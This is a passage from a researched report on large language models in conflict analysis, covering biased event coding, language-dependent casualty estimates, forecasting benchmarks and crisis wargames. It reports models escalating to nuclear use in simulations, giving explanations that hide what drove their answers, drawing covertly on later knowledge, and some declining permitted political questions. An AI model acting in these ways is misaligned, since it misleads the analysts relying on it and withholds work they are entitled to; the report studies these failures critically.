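SPD = P(coded as attack on civilians | state actor) − P(coded as attack on civilians | non-state actor)

A value of zero means both groups receive the label equally often. In Nigeria, all six models had negative values, from −0.18 for Gemma to −0.36 for Llama. The paper interprets this as a "state-actor neutrality bias", in which models excuse state forces more often "in identical tactical contexts".

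The measure cannot support that reading, because it takes no account of what the actors did. Suppose a sample has 500 events involving state forces and 500 involving other groups. Attacks on civilians make up 100 of the state events (20 per cent) and 275 of the others (55 per cent). A classifier that labelled every event correctly would have an SPD of 0.20 − 0.55 = −0.35, and so would look about as biased as Llama did in Nigeria. To bring its SPD to zero, it would have to wrongly label 175 more state events as attacks on civilians, miss 175 attacks by the other groups, or make some of each error.

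The real Nigerian sample must contain such a gap. AfroConfliBERT agreed with ACLED on 97.2 per cent of the 1,000 events and disagreed on 28. With 500 events in each group, each disagreement can move the SPD by at most 0.002, so all 28 can move it by at most 0.056. The model's SPD was −0.307, so the SPD of ACLED's own labels must lie between about −0.25 and −0.36. Most of the gap that the paper attributes to the model was therefore already in ACLED's labels. State forces may really have committed fewer of the sampled attacks, or ACLED's sources may have described some of those forces' victims as militants. A test that treats ACLED's labels as correct cannot distinguish between these explanations.

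Gaps in error rates are better evidence because they compare events of the same true type, and a perfect classifier would have none. One such gap is the difference in recall between the two groups' attacks on civilians. If a model found 70 of the 100 attacks by state forces in the invented sample and 250 of the 275 by the other group, its recall would be 70 per cent and 91 per cent respectively. The other is the difference in false alarm rates, the share of each group's other events that the model wrongly codes as attacks on civilians.

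By these measures, some models did treat the groups differently, though not all in the same direction. In Nigeria, Mistral's recall was 22.5 points lower for attacks by state forces than for attacks by others, and OLMo's was 12.5 points lower. Llama's recall was equal for both, but its false-alarm rate was 17.7 points higher for non-state actors. In Cameroon, OLMo's recall was higher for attacks by state forces, and AfroConfliBERT's false-alarm rate was 8.4 points higher for state forces. The paper reports 24 such comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about one would look significant by chance, so the small gaps deserve little weight. Mistral's 22.5-point gap, however, suggests that an agency using the model in Nigeria would miss many attacks by soldiers and police.

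### How wording changes the code

Governments and rebels choose their words carefully, and their wording should not sway a model that codes events. Muki and Owolabi added or replaced words in clear-cut event notes and counted how often a model's label changed, which they call the flip rate. For comparison, they made neutral edits, such as changing an event's day from Monday to Tuesday.

The paper's most striking figure, which also appears in its abstract and recommendations, is a flip rate of 66.7 per cent in Cameroon after the phrase "violating human rights" was added. The figure comes from six cases, four of which flipped, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 22 to 96 per cent. The results pool all six models, and every count for an added phrase is a multiple of six. Even that wide interval may therefore be too narrow, because the six cases were probably a single event note given once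 to each model.

Larger samples gave smaller effects. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" changed 21 per cent of 114 labels (interval 14 to 30), and "using excessive force" changed 19 per cent (13 to 28). Neutral edits changed 4 per cent (1 to 10). In Cameroon, the same two phrases changed 17 and 15 per cent of labels, but neutral edits changed 12 per cent, so the phrases' effect there could be noise. OLMo was the most sensitive model in Nigeria, where condemning phrases changed 34 per cent of its labels (20 to 51). AfroConfliBERT's labels never changed in Cameroon, and no kind of edit changed more than 8 per cent of them in Nigeria.

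Some of these changes may be reasonable. "Using excessive force" adds information about an event, and a human coder might also reconsider whether the victims were fighters. The changes after neutral edits are harder to defend, because the day of the week is irrelevant to whether an event was a battle.

The models' explanations would usually not have helped an analyst catch such errors, because they gave a plausible account of the event with no sign of what had changed the label. The researchers asked for short reasons before and after each flip. Llama changed its stated reason in 98 per cent of its 44 flips in Cameroon but mentioned the altered wording in only 18 per cent. Mistral mentioned it in 8 per cent of its 48 flips. The format left little room for detail, with three observations of at most twenty words each.

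### A larger model with the opposite error

Gemma 3 4B is a very small model by current standards. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than fifteen times its size, on the Pakistan data in twelve categories. Llama identified 46 per cent of government attacks on civilians in one sample and 33 per cent of the 78 such attacks in another. When it applied the label, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. In the first sample, it coded 24 per cent of the government attacks on civilians as government attacks on armed groups, which Muki and Owolabi would call false legitimation. Gemma tended to make the opposite error, so a correction designed for one model could make another model's errors worse.

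The cause may be inconsistent human labelling rather than the model. Tai and Li read a sample of the disputed cases and found near-identical reports of security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. Human coders had labelled some as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on fighters. No model can match contradictory labels, and a higher score on them would not mean better measurement. Tai and Li therefore left the entry for government attacks on civilians unchanged and rewrote two others whose rules were unclear, "assassination" and the catch-all "other". On new reports, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The share of government attacks on civilians that the model found fell from 33 to 26 per cent, even though that entry had not changed.

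In the Pakistan data, as in the West African test, someone had already picked out the events, removed the duplicates and settled who the actors were before the models read the text. Both tests therefore cover only the choice of category and leave out the steps at which one news agency story can be counted as several attacks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that the original newspaper articles for the Pakistan data are unavailable, so models read summaries by the original coders, and researchers cannot measure how far those coders agreed with one another. None of these coding tests used the strongest commercial models of 2026, which would probably make fewer errors but would still be affected by the contradictions in the labels.

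### Asking in Hebrew, asking in Arabic

Analysts also ask chatbots questions directly, and the answer can depend on the language of the question. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) took 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets from the Uppsala data. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli airstrikes and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish ones, and repeated every question 50 times. GPT-3.5 gave lower estimates in the attacker's language, by 34 per cent (plus or minus 11) in Hebrew compared with Arabic and by 33 per cent (plus or minus 12) in Turkish compared with Kurdish.

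The model also denied the attack or described a different event more often in Hebrew (50 times) and Turkish (52) than in Arabic (seven) or Kurdish (none). Some Turkish answers about strikes on Kurdish targets described thirteen dead Turkish soldiers in a cave, apparently a garbled version of a 2021 event in which the Kurdish militant group PKK killed thirteen Turkish captives.

The higher figures were inaccurate. Where Arabic news reports gave a death toll, it matched the Uppsala estimate, and GPT-3.5's Arabic answers were well above both. Steinert and Kazenwadel think that the model could not connect a particular strike with its own death toll and gave numbers from better-known attacks instead. They found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, so the model often had nothing to learn from. An analyst who averaged the answers from both languages would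 combine two errors.

A smaller check on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern. Both models answered from memory, so the result does not directly apply to a system that copies the number from a report. But such a system still has to choose when its sources disagree. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models contradictory texts in two languages and counted how often they preferred the same language regardless of which text came first. Gemma 3 4B preferred the Russian text in 22 comparisons, and the Chinese, German, English and Turkish texts in 120 to 172 each. At Belsar, a model with such a bias might accept the ministry's count of two deaths or the rebels' count of fourteen because of the language of the statement.

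Newer models still express different opinions in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (agreement only with the pro-Ukrainian statements) to 100 (agreement only with the pro-Russian ones), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The study did not cover deaths, so it cannot show whether the casualty gap persists in current models.

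### What a skewed code does

Errors in event type can mislead aid agencies and ministries, which rank places by event counts. Suppose one district has 100 battles and 20 attacks on civilians in a year, and its neighbour has 10 battles and 30 attacks. A model that finds every real attack but mislabels battles as attacks on civilians at the rate Gemma did in Cameroon would report about 38 attacks in the first district and 32 in the second. An agency with only one protection team to send would then choose the first district, although the second had more attacks.

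The opposite error is to record an attack on civilians as a battle. If the model does this when soldiers kill eight villagers, the deaths stay in the total, but a search for attacks on civilians will miss them, and the villagers may be mistaken for fighters. An investigator looking for a pattern of abuse by one army unit would have one case fewer. Muki and Owolabi warn that errors that exaggerate rebel violence can make a harsh government response look like a conclusion from neutral data.

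Changing models can create a false trend in event data, because each model has its own bias in how it labels events, and agencies replace their models often. If an early-warning desk switched from a model that overuses the label "attack on civilians" to one that underuses it, its chart would show a fall in such attacks that month even if the violence had not changed. If the bias stayed constant, a real rise in attacks would still appear as a rise.

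## Forecasting whether a conflict will escalate

A forecast can be checked only if it states an event, a place, a period and a probability. The ministry's model, for example, estimated a 9 per cent chance of at least 25 deaths in Belsar's district in the next three months, which anyone can check in June by counting the deaths. An analyst who writes that fighting around Belsar "may intensify" cannot be wrong, because any outcome fits the sentence.

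Some public systems predict a quantity instead. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes a tool that predicts how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians will occur in each province and country in each of the next six four-week periods. ACLED publishes new predictions every week, along with accuracy figures for earlier ones. A desk officer who wants to use such a tool to estimate the chance of escalation must first decide how many events would count as escalation.

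### Scoring a probability

One quiet spring at Belsar would not show that 9 per cent was right, and one massacre would not show that it was wrong. Forecasters therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

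Suppose that 20 of 100 cases escalate and a forecaster gives each case a probability of 0.2. Each case that escalates adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the total, and each case that doesn't adds (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the Brier score is (20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04) ÷ 100 = 0.16. A constant forecast of 0 would score 0.20, and a constant forecast of 1 would score 0.80. If a share q of cases escalates, the best constant forecast is q, which scores q × (1 − q). When only one case in a hundred escalates, this forecast scores 0.0099 without any knowledge of the conflicts. A vendor's Brier score of 0.01 could therefore come from excellent forecasts or worthless ones, depending on how rare escalation was.

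A forecaster who always says 0.2 is also perfectly calibrated here, since the events happen exactly as often as forecast, but this does not help a minister tell one district from another. A second forecaster might say 0.6 for twenty districts, of which 12 escalate, and 0.1 for the other eighty, of which 8 escalate. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, but scores 0.12 and identifies the districts that need attention. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort forecasts into ten probability bands and compare the average forecast in each band with the share of events that happened.

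### A test in 22 countries

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether two LLMs could predict when a conflict would escalate. The models answered yes or no to whether deaths in a country over a 30-day period would exceed 130 per cent of the recent level, and Nemkova checked their answers against ACLED's records. The test set had 660 cases from 22 countries, of which 132 escalated (20 per cent, as in the example above). Because the models gave no probabilities, Nemkova compared them by F1 instead of the Brier score.

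Nemkova also examined whether models do worse on conflicts that get little news coverage. To measure coverage, Nemkova calculated the number of English-language GDELT articles per ACLED event in each country from January 2020 to February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles but so many events that its ratio was only 4.21. The least-covered group was Myanmar, Yemen and five African countries, including Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

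Nemkova ran Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o twice, once with only the country and period in the prompt and once with ACLED's event counts for three earlier months added. One simple method used for comparison predicted escalation whenever deaths in the past fortnight were more than 1.3 times those in the fortnight before. Another was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its inputs were eleven features of the recent violence, such as total deaths and their volatility, and did not identify the country.

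The least-covered group had 210 cases, of which 53 escalated. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Nemkova reports.

| Method, least-covered group | Cases flagged | Escalations caught, of 53 | False alarms, of 157 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 210 | 53 | 157 | 0.403 |
| Recent acceleration rule | 63 | 21 | 42 | 0.362 |
| Logistic regression | 117 | 34 | 83 | 0.400 |
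| Llama, country name only | 210 | 53 | 157 | 0.403 |
| Llama with event counts | 70 | 21 | 49 | 0.342 |
| GPT-4o, country name only | 145 | 32 | 113 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 43 | 8 | 35 | 0.167 |

Llama answered yes in all 210 cases. Its recall was therefore 1 and its precision 53 ÷ 210 = 0.252, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.252 × 1 ÷ 1.252 = 0.403. That is the highest score in the table, but any method that always answered yes would have matched it. The paper's abstract states that the regression beat both LLMs in every group, but here its F1 was 0.003 lower than Llama's. The regression did have the highest F1 overall, at 0.402, compared with 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o.

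Adding the event counts lowered the overall F1 to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. Nemkova argues that the counts disrupted the models' blanket assumptions about each country without giving them a way to interpret the trend. Two hundred events in three months would be ordinary in Myanmar but alarming elsewhere. The models also had poorer evidence than the regression, because they received event counts from before the most recent period while the regression received the latest death counts, and deaths determined the correct answer.

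Part of the fall comes from F1, which favours a model that predicts escalation too often over one that predicts it too rarely. In the least-covered group, Llama with event counts flagged 40 per cent of the cases that escalated and 31 per cent of those that did not, which is weak but better than flagging every case. The regression flagged 64 and 53 per cent, only slightly better than Llama. GPT-4o did worse than chance both times, flagging a larger share of the cases that did not escalate than of those that did. The event counts did real harm in the middle group, where both models' precision dropped below the share of cases that escalated.

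Nemkova concludes that LLMs sort countries into categories and do not forecast. The first version of the prompt made that almost inevitable, since it gave only a country name, such as "Somalia", and a date, so only the date changed from month to month. Both models date from 2024, and Nemkova did not try retrieved news, solved examples or newer reasoning models. In the most-covered group, GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases. It was right 115 times and missed every escalation, but there were only five, four in Iran and one in Israel. The group also included Poland and Belarus, where there was no war to escalate.

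The link to media coverage is plausible but unproven. Nemkova could not inspect either model's training text, and a country that Arabic or French newspapers cover thoroughly would look neglected in a count of English articles. The regression scored about the same in all three groups, which is some evidence that the neglected conflicts are not simply harder to predict. Either way, an agency that plans to use a model in Myanmar should not rely on its score for Ukraine.

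### ViEWS and the pull of the recent past

Full-scale statistical systems use far more than eleven features. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the best known one, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS). It forecasts monthly deaths up to three years ahead, for countries and for grid squares about 55 kilometres across. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) calls it the best current open-source benchmark.

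That paper also gives an example of how ViEWS errs. For the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares reached that level. The forecast closely followed the previous year's deaths, with high values where people had recently died and moderate values all around. ShapeFinder, a rival model that the paper presents, predicted 8 such squares. ShapeFinder's developers chose this single example, but it illustrates a general difficulty. Last year's violence is the best clue to this year's, so statistical models are better at forecasting the continuation of a war than the start of one. Belsar's district is hard to forecast because it has been quiet for two years.

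*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes simple baselines supplied by the ViEWS team. Any new model has to beat them to show that it has learned more than where the fighting already was. One predicts zero deaths everywhere, which is right for most squares in most months. Another treats a square's monthly death counts from the past twelve months as twelve equally likely values for the coming month. A third adds the counts from the eight surrounding squares, for 108 values in all.

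No published test appears to compare a current LLM with ViEWS on the same places and months. The nearest substitute for ViEWS is Nemkova's regression, and the LLMs it outperformed are two years old. An LLM could in principle use information that ViEWS does not take as input, such as a report that ceasefire talks have collapsed or that a commander has changed sides. It is unknown whether that improves forecasts of deaths in a given district.

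### Why models must not have read the ending

LLM forecasts are harder to test fairly than those of a statistical model such as ViEWS. Developers can train a statistical model on data up to 2022 and test it on 2023. But an LLM trained on text up to 2025 may "forecast" the 2023 war in Sudan by drawing on reports of it in the training text. This data leakage affects much of the early research. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), for example, tested GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on the Horn of Africa and the Middle East from 2020 to 2024, and both models' training text covered part of that period.

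Telling a model to use only what was known before a certain date only partly stops it from using later knowledge, according to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested nine models on more than 470 questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. About 200 of the questions were settled before any of the models finished training, and the rest after all of them had. Without instructions about dates, the models scored much better on the older questions. Telling them to ignore everything after 1 January 2023 removed only 48 per cent of this advantage, and only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. Training text contains a great deal about big political events, which may be why the instruction worked less well on those questions.

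The older questions might just have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training text ended that September and DeepSeek V3.2's around the turn of the year. DeepSeek forecast better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although the two scored about equally on questions about events after both models' training text ended. DeepSeek's advantage remained when the models were asked to explain their reasoning, even though more than 98 per cent of the explanations did not refer to later events. An analyst therefore cannot rule out hindsight just by reading a model's reasoning.

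Search tools can also leak answers, because a news page with an old date may contain newer text. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a test in which the forecaster answers as if the date were 1 July 2026. A second model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, screens every web page for later information. In runs that used only web search, it withheld 16 per cent of some 300,000 pages because they contained later news or had no clear date.

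A supplier that offers a ministry an LLM with an impressive record on the wars of the past decade should have to show when the model's training ended, because only forecasts about later events count as evidence of its forecasting ability.

### Forecasting the 2026 war with Iran

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, too late to be in any current model's training data, so researchers could use it to test the models' forecasts. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) covers 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, from the eve of the first strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment, the researchers gave five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Kimi K2.5) the news published up to then and asked three to five questions, 42 in all. The news came from twelve outlets and grew from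 158 articles to 1,787. Each model had to analyse the situation and then give a probability.

The study scores the answers as 1 minus the average distance between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect score is 1 and always answering 0.5 scores 0.50.

| Theme | Example of a question | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
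| Spread to other countries | Will Britain become directly involved? | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Economic shocks | Will gas prices rise significantly? | 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Political signals | Will Iran begin ceasefire talks? | 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.78 |

The models did best with physical cause and effect, such as a halt in Qatari gas production raising prices. They did worse at judging what governments intended. The day before the strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and treated the American build-up as a bargaining tool. Claude's assessment was that a deployment of that size had created its own momentum. Gemini later rated British entry into the war as fairly likely, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it. The lowest average, 0.55, came on 3 March, when nine countries were already involved and all five models rated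 it very likely that more would join.

These scores are easy to overrate. Unlike the Brier score, the measure rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who states 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one who states 1.0 can expect 0.70. GPT-5.4 came last overall with 0.63, and caution may be part of the reason. The researchers acknowledge that differences in style distort the ranking. The main results also include no human forecaster or simple rule for comparison. Many of the questions were about whether things would get worse, in a week when nearly everything did, so a forecaster who knew nothing about Iran and always predicted the worse outcome might have scored well.

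Li, Li and Zhou do not regard the test as a benchmark. They counted an event as having happened if it occurred before they finished writing, which was at least a week after they asked the question, and they point out that a different cutoff would change some of the correct answers. Their questions set no deadline and used vague words such as "likely" and "significantly", which a proper forecast is meant to avoid. Two of the researchers had to read every response to identify the model's final probability.

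Later news may also have leaked to the model. One of Claude's answers quoted for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March, though the answer may be misdated. The researchers filtered articles by publication time but copied the text from web pages, which news outlets often update. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not screen the pages.

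The study gives stronger evidence that models can analyse a war sensibly as it unfolds than that their probabilities are reliable. It also deals entirely with one of the most heavily reported crises in the world, while a model at Belsar would have only a few radio reports to work from.

### Against expert forecasters

To compare models with people, researchers have used broader sets of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which avoids leakage by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on outcomes. Software generates the rest from databases, which include ACLED, according to Epoch AI. ForecastBench compares the models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

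In 2024 superforecasters were clearly ahead of every model. A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), and projected that models would match them in late 2026. In July 2026, a little earlier than projected, the Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. In April the superforecasters had still led on those questions by 80.3 points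 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, although they do better in teams. The Institute warns that its statistical adjustment for the age of these forecasts becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for the autumn. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August none of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably beaten the price it was given.

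Copying market forecasts would be a serious problem in conflict assessment, because nobody runs a betting market on Belsar. The test by Wang and colleagues is reassuring, because the best agents matched the market's accuracy on 54 questions even with the prediction-market sites blocked. The agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the result is fairly current. Access to news improved the forecasts of all eight models that used it, whereas event counts had mostly worsened those of the older models in Nemkova's test. The agents that read the most pages tended to gain the most, which suggests that agents would gain less in a war that few journalists cover, though the researchers did not test this.

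The best agent still had a Brier score of about 0.17 across all 287 questions, and on roughly a quarter of the questions the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5. Some agents trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, and others applied sound evidence to the wrong case. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also declined to answer some of the political questions, which is a practical problem for a foreign ministry.

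Metaculus tournaments use new human forecasts, so the objection about an old baseline does not apply to them. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots, and a score of zero means a draw. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 questions (95 per cent interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, which is statistically a draw. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, worse than the team of the ten best.

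Bots also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Together, these results show that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on general questions that resolve within weeks or months. They are weaker evidence about escalation, because the Metaculus questions include unrelated topics, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, and the Institute's announcement gives no separate score for the ACLED questions. The leading systems are also built specifically for forecasting, unlike the ordinary chatbot a desk officer might use, although Alexander (2026), in *The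 AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind.

### People forecasting with a model's help

Most agencies intend to give a model's forecast to an analyst, so how accurate the two are together matters more than how accurate the model is alone. In the best-known trial, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with access to an LLM assistant. Those with a GPT-4-class assistant were between 24 and 28 per cent more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions.

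The researchers designed one of the two stronger assistants to give bad advice, with too much confidence and too little attention to how often such events happen. In the main analysis, it helped about as much as the good one. The good assistant helped more only when the researchers excluded one unusual question. Discussing the problem may have helped people regardless of the advice, or they may have been unable to tell good advice from bad. The second explanation should worry an early-warning desk, because it would mean the desk is exposed to automation bias.

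The participants were not conflict analysts, and the models are now far better. In 2024 a person could expect to improve a model's forecast. Now that the best systems match professionals, an analyst who overrules one may make the forecast worse, unless the analyst has information the model lacks, such as what an embassy contact said that morning. Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining superforecasters with AI. That position is reasonable, but the company has a commercial interest in it, and a trial with working analysts and a 2026 system would be better evidence.

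Ministers often need conditional forecasts, such as whether violence at Belsar would become more likely if the government sent a brigade. Alexander lists conditional questions among those that AI forecasters have not yet been shown to answer well. Such forecasts are hard to score, whether a person or an AI makes them, because nobody can see what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

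## Simulating crises and advising on escalation

Planners can simulate events at Belsar with and without a government brigade. They write a role for each side, covering its aims, forces and history, and describe the situation after the attack of 3 March. One copy of a language model plays the government and another plays the commander of the Northern Front. On each turn, both receive the current situation and a list of permitted moves, such as offering talks, reinforcing a town or ambushing a convoy. Software works out the consequences of their choices and puts the new situation into the next prompt. Each move has a severity score, so the planners can compare how violent the two versions become.

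Rivera and colleagues used this design in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how one model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 moves. Scores ran from −2 for moves such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models tested escalated early, and none reduced the tension over a run. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models more aggressive. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

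An analyst might use a simulation to find moves that nobody in the office had considered, or to model a foreign leader by writing a biography and temperament into the role. Neither use produces a forecast. If the simulated commander ambushes a convoy in 70 of 100 runs, the result shows how the model behaves when given that role and list of moves. A forecast of 70 per cent would be a claim about the real Front that events could count against. More runs would make the 70 more precise but no more accurate, which *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

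### Nuclear crises between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

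At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight.

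The 95 per cent figure is the share of games with at least one tactical nuclear strike or worse, which makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. An average game had about 31 moves. If each move had an independent one-in-ten chance of being such a strike, 96 per cent of games (1 − 0.9³¹) would contain at least one. According to a critical blog post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, Payne's data show that no model chose such actions more than 11 per cent of the time.

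The post also objects to a rule that simulated accidents. Any nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, but never milder. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two because of this rule and one because Gemini deliberately chose it.

Payne's games also show how hard it is to simulate a leader. The profile of one leader, Premier Beta, lists "unpredictable" among his traits and describes his decision style as "intuitive with bravado". Payne presents Gemini's deliberate unpredictability as part of that model's strategic personality, but Gemini's private reasoning repeats "intuitive with bravado" word for word. An analyst who describes a foreign president as erratic learns nothing about the real president when the simulated one behaves erratically.

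Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of models. But it is a problem for an analyst trying to simulate a particular president, because the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the leader's biography.

### A game with two moves

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduced the crisis to two moves, "attack" and "do nothing", and ended each game at the first attack. The best outcome for a player was to attack an opponent who did nothing. Mutual restraint came next, then mutual attack, and the worst was to do nothing and be attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played every version of the game 20 times against copies of itself.

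| Version | Games ending in war, of 80 | Players who attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 52 (65%) | 79 of 160 |
| Three players, length unknown | 65 (81.3%) | 149 of 240 |
| Two players, told there are ten rounds | 80 (100%) | 132 of 160 |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 34 (42.5%) | 41 of 160 |

Adding a third player, a simple form of multipolarity, raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Some increase was to be expected, since three players have three chances to start a war. But individual players also became more aggressive, with about 49 per cent attacking in the two-player game and 62 per cent in the three-player game.

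These results match standard theories of international relations, though that may be partly because the theories were in the models' training data. When the models were told the game had ten rounds, they often used the textbook argument of reasoning backwards from the last round, where restraint has no future reward, and concluded that they should attack at once. League and Dawson saw a cruder repetition of training material in their Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events in the game. Chupilkin recommends such games for testing theoretical intuitions and generating hypotheses, and does not claim that the results apply directly to states.

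The models also differed widely, with 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ending in war across all versions, compared with 33 per cent of Sonnet's. In Payne's games without a deadline, however, Claude Sonnet 4 escalated and GPT-5.2 held back. The model versions are not the same, but the reversal suggests that a ministry could not identify a generally restrained model from its behaviour in one game.

### Asking for a recommendation

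A ministry is more likely to ask a model for advice than to have it act as a president in a simulation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested such advice more directly in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They gave seven models 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In each, the model chose how a named state should respond from two or three options. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often gave China and Russia less forceful advice than the United States and Britain.

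In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the same group (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on nuclear policy, asking every question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

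The advice also changed between runs. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation.

The advice also varied widely with the country receiving it. The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest figure for any country. In the earlier benchmark, models gave the United States more forceful advice than they gave China or Russia. The models and questions had changed between the two tests, so a bias measured in one test may not carry over to the next. Some differences may reflect countries' actual policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack,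 so advice that takes this into account might reasonably differ from advice to India.

### Do escalating players make escalatory advisers?

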